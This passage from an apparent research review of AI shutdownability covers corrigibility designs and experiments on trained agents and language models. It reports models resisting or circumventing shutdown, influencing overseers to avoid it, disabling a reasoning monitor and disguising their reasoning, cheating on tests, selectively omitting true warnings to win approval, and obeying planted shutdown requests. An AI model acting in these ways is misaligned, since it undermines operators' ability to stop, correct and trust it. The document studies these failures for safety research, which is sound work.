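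| First action | Chance of an order to stop | Chance of obeying whatever order comes | Value of an uninterrupted day |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry on as usual | 0.5 | 0.995 | 10 |
| talk the operators out of stopping | 0.1 | 0.999 | 9 |
| test the stop mechanism all day | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0 |

The agent tests all day, the kind of endless checking that Soares and colleagues feared. If it can't run the tests, it talks the operators out of stopping the factory, even if that uses up the entire day's output. It does this because an order to carry on is easier to obey, not because it wants to protect its work. If it believed that breakdowns made carrying on the harder order, it would provoke a shutdown instead. The agent again has a neutrality gap that depends on its beliefs, and now no loss of production is large enough to deter it.

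Huemer (2010) discusses the general problem in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. He argues that theories that give some reasons infinitely greater weight than others have problems when it is uncertain whether those reasons apply, and risk becoming irrelevant to decisions. In the factory, the value of the day's work would matter only when two actions had exactly the same chance of obedience, which would rarely happen.

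If a designer told the agent to ignore differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of obedience, the agent would accept each of ten changes that lowered that chance by 0.9 points, and the total drop would be 9 points.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon illustrate the problem with a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else. It might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive has some chance of killing somebody. They reply that a shutdown order is easier to handle because it is fairly clear and people can model its consequences. When an autopilot shuts down, a qualified pilot can take over, and other systems can be built to reach a safe state on their own. This is a good answer to uncertainty about what follows a shutdown, but it doesn't address uncertainty about whether an order will come or whether the agent will manage to obey it. Their model treats the order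 as given, so the agent can't influence the operators. They leave the implementation for future work.

### Rewarding the act of waiting

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) avoids part of this problem by rewarding the agent for its actions rather than their probable results. In a version of the off-switch game, the agent receives five scores, each weighted less than the one before.

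| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or turning itself off |
| switch access | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, less if it changes |
| truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| low impact | 0 if other goals stay as achievable as before, down to −1 |
| task | the ordinary value of the result |

The ordering that Nayebi calls lexicographic uses finite weights. If the task score stays between −16 and 16 and the impact score is always 0 or −1, weights of 67, 35, 34, 33 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. Waiting instead of acting then gains 134 points on deference and loses at most 68 + 33 + 32 = 133 on truthfulness, impact and the task, so the agent always waits.

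That comparison doesn't use any forecast about the human, so Rob would ask Alice about the hotel no matter how often he thought she made mistakes. Nayebi notes that the result holds for error-prone humans and for any division of information between the human and the agent.

The switch-access score depends on the agent's beliefs, because it measures the change in the agent's own estimate that the switch works. If the agent thinks a circuit feeds only spare lamps, its estimate doesn't change when it proposes to cut the circuit, so it loses no points. The score also penalises improvements. An agent that repairs a jammed switch, raising its chance of working from 50 to 99 percent, loses 0.49 × 35, or about 17 points. The proof that the agent preserves its switch doesn't rely on this score, because the proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch.

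Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has to learn its scores. With the weights above and perfect planning, the bound is about 9 percent if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01. The paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem requires the error to stay within the limit in every possible history. The difference matters because an estimate can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a rare event such as a shutdown.

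Finite weights also become less reliable over many rounds, because later rewards add up. Nayebi's theorem for repeated play requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain or lose later. By the paper's formulas, that is possible only if the agent values each round at less than a tenth of the one before. Nayebi puts the limit at a third, but raising the fourth weight far enough also forces up the three above it. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards and proposes, as future work, weights that spread further apart when the agent becomes more uncertain.

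The agent's beliefs about its task can still affect whether people stop it. Once it has met the higher-ranked requirements, it picks the true message with the best expected result for the task. Suppose the factory agent thinks that operators will approve its plan 90 percent of the time if it reports that output is up, but 50 percent of the time if it adds that boiler pressure is rising. Both reports are true, but the expected task score is 9 with the first and 5 with the second, so the agent leaves out the boiler pressure. Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit something crucial, and relies on the low-impact score to prevent harm. The omission changes that score only if it affects one of the goals the designer chose to track. Adding a separate correction to the task score within each model would remove the agent's reason to prefer approval, and therefore this reason to omit the boiler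 pressure.

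## What have tests on trained systems shown?

Changing the reward or giving a clearer instruction can make a trained system much less likely to resist shutdown. It is still unknown how vague beliefs affect that resistance, because most of the tests described here gave the system exact information about what would happen. The test that came closest to examining vague beliefs varied whether a system could check that a shutdown request was genuine.

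### Forced obedience and free refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation* tests Hudson's design in a gridworld, a simulated map of square tiles. The agent, a small neural network, earns a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, and less if it takes longer. On the way it must cross two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown attempt 90 percent of the time. Only one tile uses the approved shutdown channel, and each tile has a button that disables that tile. Most of the agents tested could also refuse the approved signal.

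Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. These are the results when the approved tile was active and the other was already off.

| Agent | Disabled the approved tile | Refused its signal | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward | 0% | 86% | 8% |
| extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 0% | 84% | 8% |
| extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 0% | 83% | 9% |
| unable to refuse | 80% | 0% | 2% |
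| Hudson's transformation | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The agents that couldn't refuse the signal usually disabled it, much as Carey's faulty agent bypassed its button. The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the tile sent a signal.

The behavior of the agents with the reward of 128 is harder to explain. Their reward was four times the value of the goal, so an ideal agent would accept shutdown and keep stepping back onto the tile until a signal came. The trained agents did neither. They started with 512 practice episodes in which they always refused, then had only 1,024 episodes to learn something better. The transformed agents received a bonus of 8 each time they chose to accept, whether or not a signal came, and that bonus is probably much easier to discover. The comparison therefore partly measures how quickly agents learn from each kind of reward. It also shows that a trained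 agent may not follow the incentives that a formula gives it.

In a second gridworld, the agent collects fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. On the maps with the most fruit, agents that couldn't refuse the update picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision in 32 steps, while ordinary agents picked 7.82. The agents that couldn't refuse also picked a third fewer ripe fruits, so they gave up something of value to avoid the update. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 percent of tests. With a large fixed reward for updating, acceptance fell from 96 percent on maps with plenty of fruit to 74 percent on maps with little.

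These experiments support using a learned estimate in place of exact values, but only in familiar conditions. Hudson tested the first group of agents on the same four versions of the map they had trained on, with the same 90 percent chance of a signal. Refusal always worked, so the agents never faced doubt about whether it would, which can make a transformed agent disable its signal. Hudson also counted disabling the unapproved tile as correct behaviour, so an agent that passed the test could still block an emergency shutdown that its designers hadn't listed.

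### Describing the goal in a prompt

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models without retraining them. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, but the tests contradicted the specification, so the only way to pass was to cheat. In the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected a plan to cheat. The models could disable the monitor by writing one line to a settings file.

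With the original goal, the prompt told each model to pass the tests without getting caught. The other version described the transformed goal.

| Model | Disabled the monitor, original goal | Disabled the monitor, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| average | 73.4% | 1.0% |

Under the original goal, Kimi-K2.5 also tried to disguise its reasoning in 46.6 percent of cases. The rate fell to 0.2 percent under the new goal, but all three models still cheated about as often as before, or more often.

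The second prompt's wording weakens the evidence from the drop from 73.4 to 1.0 percent, because it told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model could get a perfect score by obeying that phrase, whether or not it adopted the rest of the goal. A useful comparison would keep the original goal and add a plain instruction to leave the monitor on. Hudson expects models to learn the transformation more robustly if it is applied in training, but has not yet tested this on language models.

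### Giving something up to delay shutdown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce the same-length preferences that Thornley proposes. Their agents collect coins in grids like the one in Thorstad's objection, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Coins earn less reward if the agent keeps choosing the same game length over a run of 32 attempts.

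They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(L) log₂ P(L),

where P(L) is the chance that the agent's game has length L. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Leaving aside a discount on later coins, usefulness is

Σ P(L) × E(coins given L) / (most coins possible given L).

As Thorstad objects, an agent can score 1 on this measure and still miss coins that only a longer game offers.

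The table gives results on new grids for two standard training methods, PPO and A2C.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| PPO, neutrality reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, neutrality reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time would score a neutrality of 0.747, so these agents still lean noticeably towards one length in many grids. Their higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on.

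Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. It reached a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0.966. They then gave it a harder choice, in which it could make a longer game more likely by influencing a human overseer. This raised its expected reward overall but lowered its reward for each length of game. The ordinary model influenced the overseer in 91 percent of cases and the neutral one in 47 percent. A model with Thornley's neutrality would never influence the overseer. The neutral model may have learned to choose at random, since choosing randomly between two options would give a rate of about 50 percent.

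The researchers later ran a better version of this test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama. Random choice can't explain the trained models' figures, which are well below one half. When influencing shutdown gave a better score for every length of game, a case where neutrality permits it, Qwen tended to influence shutdown but Llama still tended not to. This suggests that Llama had partly learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

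This test comes the closest of these tests to measuring a neutrality gap, because the model can give up part of its score to change the chance of shutdown. But the model has exact values for every probability and score.

### Unclear instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered further problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

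An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's message.

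Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of each version. It used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
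| shutdown has priority, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

In the other 93 percent of runs, Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, and it sometimes ran no command at all, apparently treating that as the way to accept shutdown. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

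A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated the comparison on o4-mini, with 100 runs for each version. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15 percent of runs with the original instruction and in none with the clarified one. The true rate with the clarified instruction could still be up to about 3 percent, since a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in 100 runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With no failures in 1,000 runs, the limit would be about 0.3 percent.

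The clarified instructions settled which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. The model already had the information that a particular command would shut it down and leave its task unfinished. The clarification changes how the model values the two outcomes, much like raising s relative to n, but gives it no new information about how likely either outcome is.

The separation isn't perfect, because Gemini was also uncertain about its situation. With the plain instruction to allow shutdown, it raised the possibility in 89 percent of the non-compliant runs that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what people want gives an agent a reason to defer. Here uncertainty seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because the model had to guess what the user wanted when asking might have helped.

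Google DeepMind concludes that the set-up provides little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objects that a model may see that staying on helps it finish tasks but still give more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter also thinks that writing an instruction against each harmful shortcut wouldn't work for long. One of the investigators replies that reasoning about a single assigned task is enough to explain the results. Both accounts fit the data, and both give designers reason to worry about an agent that meets a conflict its instructions don't cover.

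### Doubt about who is asking

These models date from 2025. In 2026, *ShutdownMod* tested seven newer ones by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. The main version of the test names the model's trusted operator, lets the model check the signature on a request, and lists the available replies, including one that stops work. An earlier version had none of these features, so a model couldn't tell a real request from an attacker's.

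The first two columns below give the share of genuine requests that each model failed to obey on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a request planted in a file or query result, when it had no way to check whether the request was genuine.

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
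|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 appears to resist shutdown when the check is absent and to obey fully when it is present, as expected of a model that refuses only when it doubts the sender. Gemini obeyed almost every sender. A model can therefore show low resistance to genuine requests because it is gullible, which would matter if a hijacker could send a shutdown request.

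The comparison can't show how much of the change came from the signature check, because the main version also gave clearer instructions on how to stop. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every refusal. In recorded sessions with real software developers, 60.8 percent of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. A warning about its token budget told Kimi K3 to stop, but the model took it as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

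*ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The test measures what a model does after a request arrives, whereas the neutrality gap concerns what an agent will give up to make a request more or less likely.

### An experiment on vague beliefs

To measure that gap under ambiguity, researchers would need to vary how much an agent knows about n and s while keeping the correction fixed. They could adapt the choices that Cullen and colleagues gave their models. Suppose a model runs the factory for a day, aiming for the highest score. The operators have an even chance of pressing the button, and a press adds a correction of 10. For a flat fee, the model can change the chance of a press to 10 or 90 percent. The researchers raise the fee in small steps and record the highest fee the model accepts.

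A file of 100 possible customers could replace Ellsberg's urns. One customer, drawn at random, determines whether the day is worth 4 or 16. The file holds 50 customers of each kind in the version with known odds, and an unknown mix in the ambiguous version. The same method works for shutdown, with values of −6 and 6.

The table shows the highest fee that three kinds of agent would pay, calculated from the formulas for their decision rules. The first agent assumes even odds when the mix is unknown. The smooth agent uses a logarithm and gives equal weight to the two extreme mixes.

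| What the model knows | Single belief | Worst-case rule | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| work is worth 10, shutdown 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| work is worth 16, shutdown 0 | 2.4 for fewer presses | 2.4 for fewer presses | 2.4 for fewer presses |
| work is worth 4 or 16, known even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| work is worth 4 or 16, unknown odds | 0 | 2.4 for more presses | 0.44 for more presses |
| shutdown is worth −6 or 6, unknown odds | 0 | 2.4 for fewer presses | 0.44 for fewer presses |
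| both vary together, unknown odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row tests whether the model responds to a gap at all. If it gives up nothing there, its zeros elsewhere mean little. The third row separates ambiguity from ordinary risk, since a model that avoids variable scores would give something up for more presses even when it knew the odds. The last row tests the constant-difference condition. A model that gives something up for fewer presses in every row, including the first, probably resists shutdown for some other reason.

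Researchers would have to keep the instructions the same throughout and tell the model plainly that it may buy either change. Otherwise, a model might refuse to pay only because it thinks it isn't allowed to. Researchers could also replace shutdown with an unrelated event that has the same payoffs, to see whether the word "shutdown" itself affects the choice. They could offer each model Ellsberg's original urn bets first, to see whether its choices there predict how much it pays to influence the button.

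A model may not value a score that is only stated in a prompt. Training an agent on these payoffs would avoid that problem, but it could also remove the ambiguity. If half of the training days were worth 16 and half were worth 4, an agent that learned from average rewards would come to act as if the odds were even. The researchers would therefore have to train it on many different mixes and then test it with files whose mix it could not infer.
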